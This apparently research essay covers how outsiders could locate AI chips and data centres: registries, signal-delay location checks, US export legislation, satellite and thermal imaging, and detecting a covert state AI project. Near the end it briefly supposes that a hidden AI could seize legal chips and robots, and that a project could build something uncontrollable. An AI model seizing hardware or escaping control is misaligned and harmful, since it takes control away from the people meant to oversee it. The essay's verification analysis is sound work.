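China makes some AI chips itself. Epoch relies on outside analysts for Huawei's volumes and expects the company to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of memory is a large part of the reason, but memory bought earlier makes China's chip production harder to estimate. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just as American controls were cutting off those sales. If a chip takes eight stacks, that would be enough for 875,000 chips, and nobody could use foreign memory companies' current sales to infer when China made them.

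Somewhat reassuringly, a separate count from customs and production data places about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China, including Chinese-made chips, while Epoch's ownership and smuggling estimates add up to about 8%. The gap of two percentage points would have been 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though the counts cover different periods, and the first goes by location and the second by owner.

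The totals exclude older data-centre chips because Epoch's figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. These chips add little to the world's computing power, but they matter at low thresholds. The A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, is a bit under a third as fast, so about 500 A100s could do the 180-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP that takes 160 H100s.

Epoch also leaves out gaming GPUs, which some AI developers use. Millions of people buy these for ordinary purposes, so a registry that included them would consist almost entirely of harmless owners. Leaving them out makes sense if dangerous training needs large clusters of data-centre chips, but less sense if developers can distribute training across enough small machines instead.

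Even a complete list of chip owners would omit most users, because they rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on, and Epoch attributes it to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Some Chinese companies also rent advanced chips abroad. To find a project that rents, a searcher needs the cloud company's customer records and some idea of what each customer is running. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that begins to block Chinese companies from using clusters that could train advanced models, which gives cloud companies a reason to find out who their customers are.

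### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would replace these estimates with a record for each chip. The maker would enter the serial number at the factory, each sale would update the recorded owner and site, and proof of destruction would close the entry. If 1.5% of the chips registered at a site were missing, inspectors who checked 200 random entries would have about a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. They would know the serial number of any chip they found missing, but not its location.

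Location checks by signal delay could help with that. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Because signals have a maximum speed, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* ÷ 2,

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. A reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is within 200 kilometres. A data centre in Singapore could meet that limit for a server in the same city. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

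The method sets only a maximum distance, so it cannot distinguish between towns on opposite sides of a nearby border. Congested networks also slow legitimate replies, so a strict limit would cause false alarms. The hardware must contain a unique key that nobody can extract, or a different machine could answer in its place. It also needs built-in software that signs replies promptly and that the owner cannot alter, and a connection to trusted servers within a few hundred kilometres.

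Such checks would not work on most chips already sold. Nobody can add a protected key to a chip made without one. If a chip has a key, the maker might be able to supply the rest in a software update, but the owner must install the update and keep the chip connected. Legitimate companies would probably cooperate, but people holding smuggled chips, the ones the searcher most wants to find, would not. A registry would at least let the searcher identify which chips had stopped responding.

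In late November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the location of processors for American government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

### Legislation in the United States

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The committee's version did not require location-tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let companies' existing security practices count toward compliance. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

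The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The introduction of Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

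By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that it had changed little in the negotiations.

The committee's version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to this delay and notes that the bill permits "periodic" on-site audits as one mechanism. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive, so Rehman argues for random or very short-notice visits. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the department, which could settle for something weak.

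Even a strict version would cover only some of the chips that a worldwide search needs to find. It applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the department used the full year, the requirement would begin around the end of 2027. If the world's stock keeps growing about 2.6-fold a year, it would reach around 135 million H100-equivalents by then, nearly all sold before the requirement began.

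The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants. The Senate passed it by late May 2026, and the House must also approve it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected if their original information led to a successful enforcement action, and that the government would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. This could raise the detection rate, on which Epoch's estimate depends heavily, because brokers, shippers and data-centre staff see shipments that never appear in public records. But the reward depends on someone paying a fine, so an engineer who reported a foreign government's secret cluster might receive nothing.

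## Finding large data centres from outside

A data centre that holds 100,000 AI chips uses as much electricity as a small city and turns nearly all of it into heat. It therefore needs a lot of electrical and cooling equipment, most of which usually stands outdoors, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, relies heavily on such images. By late November 2026, it listed 99 sites.

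### What a large site looks like from above

The first visible sign is usually construction. Crews clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in the catalogue, so a searcher has many chances to notice a site before it opens.

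A large new building in a satellite image could be a data centre, a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre. Cooling units, rectangular boxes with fans on top, surround the building or cover its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation, which converts high-voltage power from the grid, is nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. To identify these features, analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground or less. To count small fans, they need about 30 centimetres.

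Not all three features are visible at every data centre. Substations in China are often indoors, as are some in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space.

Searchers can also use images to check what companies announce. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna said that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from earlier that month in which parts of the foundations were still missing. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December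 2026. A searcher who relied on its announcements would have expected working computers there more than a year too early.

### How Epoch AI discovers a site

Epoch AI first hears of most large data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, and then looks for them in satellite images. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and its analysts read that some were in Madison County. They looked over the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. If they can't find a site in images, they search for documents that might give its address. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

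This method works only if somebody has mentioned the site, and searching without such a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch. Automated detection is still mostly an idea, because it would require many training images and data centres look too much like other industrial buildings.

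Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost at least $144 million, and probably far more at the resolution needed to count cooling fans. A government could afford that, or use its own satellites, but it would still have to examine all the images. It could save effort by starting near power stations and high-voltage lines.

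In the United States, permits often supply the missing details. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and local governments often publish the applications. These list the number and capacity of the generators and may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to how much electricity the finished site will use. It is becoming less reliable, because Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for much less than the whole site. Permits also describe plans, which may change, and many governments don't publish the permits.

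### From fans to megawatts

Once analysts have found a site, they estimate its size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate for the whole site is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

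IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling also removes from power supplies and lighting. The analysts calculate the entire facility's power capacity by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit stated how much water the towers could handle, 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permitted capacity is

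144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Omaha is one of only two cases in which the analysts could compare the model with a known cooling capacity, and the model matched both almost perfectly. In other cases they could compare it only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. However, they had adjusted the model using these same cases after finding larger errors, so it may do worse on new sites.

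Epoch AI judges that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true value is usually between 71% and 140% of the estimate. That is accurate enough to judge how large a rival is. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record grows by a factor of 1.4 in about three and a half months.

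Analysts can make larger errors when they misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed, so they look for several independent sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147.

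To convert a data centre's megawatts to computing capacity, the analysts need to know which chips are inside, and they can't see those from above. They usually assume that a company is running the chips it was buying three months earlier. If the company has bought from a smuggler or used old stock, the estimate of computing capacity can be badly wrong even when the power estimate is right.

### Colossus 2 from first image to power estimate

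SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest site in the catalogue. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the site's growth using images, drone photographs and company statements. The table compares what was visible with the AI server power reported in SpaceX's S-1, a filing American companies make before selling shares to the public.

| Date | What was visible | Server power, from the filing | Estimated IT power |
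|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | | 0 |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for 200 MW; gas turbines only partly connected | | 0 |
| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | One array of very large fans working, a second half built | 430 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of computers | about 830 MW | 946 MW |

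The last column is the server power multiplied by 1.14, the standard allowance for other computing equipment. So the 946-megawatt figure comes from the company's own disclosure, and the images serve as a check. An outsider with only the cooling estimate of 850 megawatts would have been about 10% too low.

The turbines provide another check. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted turbines totalling about 1.3 gigawatts in images from mid-May 2026. Dividing by 1.4, the ratio for companies other than the cloud giants, gives about 930 megawatts of IT power. By late November, Epoch AI put the site at 1,246 megawatts.

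Satellite images helped outsiders check Elon Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. According to the timeline above, 239 megawatts of IT power were in use at the time.

The number of chips is much less certain than the power. Adding up the filing's figures gives at least 440,000 by June. Cleanview says roughly 550,000, and *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) gives 770,000 for July. Some of the difference may come from counting chips that were not yet running.

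As of May 2026 Colossus 2 had no utility power, so grid records would have missed it almost entirely. Its electricity came from turbines on the site of an old power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Permits were misleading too, because Mississippi's environmental regulator had approved 41 permanent generators but the company had installed none of them. The turbines actually running were on trailers, so the regulator treated them as exempt from permitting for up to a year. Groups that sued the company believed there were 33 turbines, the regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in the May images. The company was adding turbines throughout the spring, so each count may have been roughly right at the time.

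A site this expensive also shows up in other companies' accounts. The catalogue's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion, and few builders can spend that without outside suppliers and lenders. SemiAnalysis's *xAI's Colossus 2* used disclosures from Solaris, which rents out turbines, to calculate that it had committed about 1,140 megawatts to xAI, including about 240 at the older Colossus 1. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts running by the second quarter of 2027, so its investors could learn about the expansion well in advance.

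Burning so much gas also causes air pollution that can be measured from space. NASA's TEMPO instrument measures pollution over the contiguous United States every hour, in pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* used it to track emissions from the Southaven turbines as they rose far above the level the permit implied. This method could reveal a large private power plant even if its turbines were hard to count. It would not help with a data centre that takes clean electricity from the grid, and an analyst would have difficulty separating polluters that are close together.

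### Heat and electricity use

Ordinary photographs are better at showing that a data centre exists than at showing whether it is running. Thermal images can help show whether it is running. In March 2026, the data company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a site in Vineland, New Jersey, and found no sign of heat from a hall that a database had listed as operational since October (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*). In July, it found that a hall in Muskogee, Oklahoma, listed as under construction, was already giving off heat (*Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live*). SynMax sells these flights, so it has an interest in showing that other sources are unreliable, but the two cases are specific enough for others to check.

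Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but flying one over a foreign country requires either that country's cooperation or secrecy. The best commercial alternative is HotSat-2, a thermal satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, which can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, day and night. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that HotSat-2 lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure the absolute temperature of the sea surface, and that satellites with those channels take much coarser images. HotSat-2 is therefore better suited to picking out a hot roof or cooling unit from its cooler surroundings than to measuring warm water released into the sea.

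*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips run and need cooling around the clock. But other facilities can cause false alarms. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a bitcoin mine that also runs day and night and uses 700 megawatts, as much as some of the largest AI sites.

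Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's typical load as high, continuous and almost flat, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. This difference would help distinguish data centres from offices and shops, but not AI data centres from bitcoin mines or ordinary cloud computing. A searcher would also need the other government's help or a source inside the utility to get such records from abroad.

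### How much of the world's computing is on the map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 American sites mapped at the catalogue's launch held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered by November 2025. Press reports disagreed on the catalogue's coverage, and TechSpot mistakenly gave 15% as the share held by data centres missing from the map.

Coverage has grown quickly since then. It was 26% at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, and 44% across 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because the mapped sites' computing capacity and the world total are both estimates. If the world had about 40 million H100-equivalents that autumn, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, more than 20 million were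 outside the mapped sites.

Most of the data centres missing from the analysts' list are probably not hidden. The analysts generally start with the largest sites, and they leave out most data centres that opened before 2024. They also say that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 20 million H100-equivalents would fill about 400 sites of 50 megawatts each. Finding those sites would take many more analysts but perhaps no new methods.

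The chance of finding a particular project depends so much on its size that the average coverage is a poor guide to it. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, it is likely that few sites are larger than the ones already found, so the list may be nearly complete for the largest sites. But a six-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 21 megawatts, and Epoch AI's catalogue contains few sites that small, so the chance of finding such a project there is probably far below 45%.

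The Federation of American Scientists points out that small sites can also occupy existing buildings in cities or on industrial estates, without the rows of equipment that surround a large campus. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so even specialists' estimates of how many sites a complete list should contain differ by a factor of four.

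### Who uses a known site

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 276,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*). The June entry in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* records no major changes since February except some new solar panels. A searcher who relied on satellite images would have attributed the whole site to SpaceXAI instead of Anthropic.

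The searcher could have learned about the deal from SpaceX's S-1 filing, which disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Many other arrangements are secret. Google Omaha is one of the best-measured sites in the catalogue, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still marks its suggested user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Some sites also have several users. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself, and photographs can't show how they divide the chips.

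A site's purpose can change too. GlobeSt reports that Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data centre and that the company turned it towards frontier AI in 2025. A searcher who had earlier dismissed it as harmless would have had to look again. The cooling equipment also looks the same when the chips switch from inference to training.

This matters most to an actor that wants to stop particular projects. Disabling Colossus 1 in June 2026 would have interrupted Anthropic's work, but SpaceXAI would have kept most of its computing power, which was at Colossus 2. Anthropic could have moved work to other rented data centres, and the searcher would have needed to see Anthropic's contracts to know which ones.

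### China's visible data centres

Only three of the 86 sites in the September catalogue were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which republishes the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against treating it as a measure of where companies are building. The low number isn't due to a higher size requirement, because the analysts accept smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the map more balanced.

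A Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best documented of the three. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it from October 2023, when crews began clearing land. Only two of its three zones later received enough cooling for AI work. This difference suggests that satellites can sometimes distinguish AI data centres from others, at least when the two kinds stand side by side, although Scher and Thiergart doubted that they could.

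The analysts also worked out when each building started operating. Some images showed coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. They also used water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and Chinese public documents, including a local government's announcement that it had completed the acceptance filing for another building in September 2026.

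By August 2026 the operating buildings at Horinger had an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That was about 18% of the power and 7% of the computing capacity then estimated for Colossus 2. The percentages differ because Huawei's chips do much less work per unit of electricity. If Horinger contained the same Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the site would look the same from above. The estimate of its computing capacity therefore depends on the assumption that Huawei fills the site with its own chips, which is reasonable but isn't based on the images.

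The map also shows Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing. The data that Globaia (2026) republished list about 213,000 H20s there, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, equivalent to about 32,000 H100s. Together, Horinger and Zhangbei have about 113,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had roughly 1.7 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so the two sites account for only about 7% of even that earlier total.

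Chinese statistics show that many more sites exist. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023 and 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the Chinese term for those built mainly for AI. These figures give a searcher a minimum number of sites to look for, but they are three years old and include only the sites the Chinese government chose to count publicly.

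## Finding a large project that a state conceals

The hardest government to search is one that decides to hide part of its computing power before any agreement or threat exists. It can set chips aside while buying them is still routine and nobody is tracking serial numbers, and it can order private firms to help.

A supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before it signs a deal with the United States, and that both governments are competent, the Chinese at diverting chips and the Americans at carrying out the plan. It estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

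"Unambiguous" is a strict standard. A project can count as undetected here even if American analysts strongly suspect it, because a gap in a company's inventory could also be a bookkeeping error. The standard suits a treaty, whose members need proof before they accuse anyone. An actor willing to attack on suspicion would find more of the real projects but also hit more innocent sites.

### How many chips could disappear

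Auditors can look for chips that a state is diverting by comparing the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC with the hardware they find. If they miss the diversion, the project may still be discovered once it is running. AI Futures Project thinks this very likely for a large project, though with less confidence. It expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and new ways of monitoring AI work will make it very confident that no such project exists.

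The scenario and the discussion around it contain several figures for the hidden stock of chips. The table converts them to the same units, using the scenario's worldwide total of 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The last column assumes that the chips run at the speed of an H100 and are in use 40% of the time.

| Figure | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year |
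|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the authors' interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Stock assumed in the scenario's covert-project branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| The authors' median, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Everything left if auditors trace 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |

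The figures are compatible. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* presents 1.5% as the worst case, and that is about the top of the estimated interval. The percentages also depend on the date. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and if the world's stock grew two and a half times during 2029, the median of 1.5 million would be 0.3% of it and the branch's 500,000 would be 0.1%.

The project in the paper's branch is small by the paper's estimates, with a third as many chips as the median estimate and a sixth as many as the worst case. It is also smaller than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, although those chips went to many buyers. A tougher test of the plan would assume a stock at or above the median.

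### Small share, large computer

A quarter of one percent is 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the summer of 2026. They could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. In a year they could perform about 95 times the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and six times the highest proposed legal limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

At today's ratio of roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the project would draw about 500 megawatts, three times as much as the computers at Huawei's Horinger campus. Chips made in 2029 will need less power for the same work, but at roughly this scale, the methods used to find large commercial sites still have a fair chance of finding the building, although recognising its purpose is harder.

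### Why the authors expect a slow project

One reader of the scenario asked why the covert project needs more than ten years to do one year of work. The deal stops the leading companies about a year before they would have reached superintelligence in 2031. The covert project takes until about 2043 to reach TED-AI, the scenario's term for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work, and until 2044 to reach superintelligence.

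AI Futures Project replied that computing power is one of the main drivers of AI progress and that the covert project has very little of it. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so the legal research effort has 200 times as many chips as the covert project. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team says the covert project has about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal.

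If progress depended only on research compute, a project with a thirtieth of a company's chips would need 30 years to do what the company does in one. Fourteen years is less than half that. A figure below 30 is reasonable because the covert project can learn from published research and improve its own algorithms, but nobody has good data on how far below.

The team also expects the project to have trouble using the expert-level AIs that the deal permits, because those run in data centres where monitors would look for anyone using them for forbidden research. Overall, the same team member puts the chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then is more like 50%, so the planners regard a secret project as the smaller danger.

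### Doubts about the estimate

Critics have objected most to the assumption about algorithms. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so that none gains a secret lead, but a covert project can read the publications too. To address this, Plan A would hold back better algorithms and let legal AI improve mainly through more chips, because a hidden project can copy algorithms but not chips. According to a podcast host who interviewed him, one of its authors has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the work of holding algorithms back, because compulsory publication would not discourage research enough. The fourteen-year estimate therefore depends on regulators in several countries being able to slow the development of better algorithms.

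A commenter under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* noted that in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group, a fictional company used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce Agent-5, a superintelligent system. The covert project's 500,000 chips could do that much arithmetic in about six and a half years, and the median stock of 1.5 million could do it in about two. This comparison leaves out a lot, since the fictional company had very capable AIs doing its research. But it suggests that a shortage of computation alone would not hold back a medium-sized hidden project for a decade, and that a delay that long would have to come from research the project hasn't done.

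The commenter also asked about a leap to a different, more brain-like design. The reply was that such leaps seem rare with far less computing power than the frontier uses, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is reasonable evidence that a leap won't happen in any given year, but weaker evidence that none will happen in fourteen years.

Growth in the open projects matters even more to the argument. Forethought, a research group that criticises the plan, notes in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden stock that starts at 0.25% of the total and never grows would end at 0.000025%, but it would still perform 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The shrinking share matters if the danger is that China gains an advantage over everyone else. It doesn't matter if the danger is that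 a careless project builds something nobody can control, because the compute required to do so doesn't rise when other people buy more chips.

AI Futures Project told a reader who would rather destroy the chip industry's equipment that a long shutdown would make a hidden project even more dangerous. By 2040, a project with 100,000 chips could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The reader replied that Plan A has its own weakness, because a secret AI that got ahead could take over some of the enormous stock of legal chips and robots, and would have much less to seize in a world without them.

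Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the parties must still trust each other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the rules of evidence, and that many of the systems the plan needs do not exist yet. The accuracy of the declarations directly affects the missing share. If they understate a world stock of 200 million chips by 1%, two million chips are missing from the start, which is more than the plan's median estimate for the whole covert project.

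### People who know about the project

A hidden site needs builders, electricians, engineers, guards and researchers, and any of them might talk. Suppose that 1,000 people know enough to expose a project and that each has a 1-in-5,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

in a year and about 63% over five years. With 3,000 people it is 45% in a year and 95% over five. Nobody has measured the individual rate, and a government that screens its staff can lower it, so these figures are only illustrative.

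One electrician who gives a name or a district can narrow the search from a whole country to a few dozen buildings, and a source inside the project can describe the work.

Whistleblowers have exposed secret programmes that officials had missed for years. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. American inspectors had visited the complex during the 1960s without finding its underground plutonium plant. Vanunu spent 18 years in prison, so his example may deter as many potential whistleblowers as it encourages. Someone inside a Chinese programme would probably face harsher punishment, and would also need a safe way to reach a foreign government or reporter.

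Employing many people on a secret project doesn't guarantee that word of it will reach those searching for it. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence learned a great deal about it from sympathetic scientists such as Klaus Fuchs, while Germany and Japan apparently learned very little. The Soviet Union had sources inside the project, and anyone searching for a concealed AI project in China in 2030 would need them too.

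That may be difficult. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources there between 2010 and 2012. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where an officer will meet a source. It still argues that AI will make human sources more important, because technical collection will become cheap for everyone and its results will be full of disinformation and noise. The CIA has an interest in that conclusion because it runs human sources, but the reasoning seems sound for a hidden data centre, where the hard part is learning what an ordinary-looking building is for.

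Human sources also cause false alarms. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had invented the story, and the American government used it in 2003 to justify a war. An actor planning to stop AI projects by force could make the same mistake, especially if rivals realised that they could provoke an attack on each other by planting a convincing source.

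A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but did not explain the estimate. The same discussion contains more useful evidence, a report from *The Economist* on China's attempt to build an EUV machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips. A team that included former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, had finished a prototype in 2025 and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters revealed this in December of that year. Outsiders therefore learned about a secret and strategically important technology project several years after it began, but before the machine had made a working chip.

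### Contracts and money

An investigator can start with procurement records and try to work out who the buyer really is. They take a published contract, look up who owns the buyer and the supplier, and follow the chain of ownership until it reaches a ministry, an army unit or a weapons company.

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) traces restricted chips to institutions in China. One university in the sheet has supplied the Marine Design and Research Institute of China, whose ultimate owner is China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned weapons manufacturer. The listed purpose was remote control of a container terminal. Another entry concerns a facial-recognition server for "smart classrooms" at Minzu University, which serves China's ethnic minorities. Both entries show how an ordinary contract can connect a chip to an institution of interest, though neither looks like a secret AI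 project.

China's armed forces also disclose many of their purchases. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of AI-related documents that the military had published over three years and found that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) examined 856 organisations involved in building China's AI infrastructure and found that 88 had ties to the military, the defence industry or entities under sanctions. It also projects that China will have much more computing power than official targets call for. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has an incentive to report alarming findings.

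Those 88 organisations would be a sensible place to start, but military ties are a poor test for a secret project. Most of the organisations are presumably doing ordinary work, and a government could use a company with no such ties. Published tenders also show only what the state is willing to reveal. They are more likely to expose a hidden site through a detail its planners thought too routine to classify, such as a supplier's contract for transformers or a job advertisement in an unexpected town.

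Buying 500,000 H100s would cost $25 billion at 2026 prices, at about $50,000 for each chip with its server and networking. That is roughly a tenth of China's announced annual defence budget. If the state diverts chips that companies have already bought, much of this money never passes through a secret account. But a company will then have paid for more chips than its electricity bills and customer revenue can explain, and an auditor could test for that discrepancy with the method Epoch AI used on CoreWeave.

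Investigators often combine financial and human evidence. In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya's secret nuclear programme. The agencies knew about the cargo because they had penetrated the supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya gave up the programme two months later. Its scientists had been buying from Khan's network since about 1997, so it took around six years to expose the programme, even with sources among the suppliers.

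### How long secret nuclear sites lasted

Governments have hidden nuclear facilities from determined searchers since the 1940s, and several cases are now well documented. The dates below are approximate and mark when outsiders identified the site or made it public. Foreign intelligence services sometimes knew earlier.

| Facility | Work began | Exposed | Interval | What gave it away | Time in operation by then |
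|---|---|---|---|---|---|
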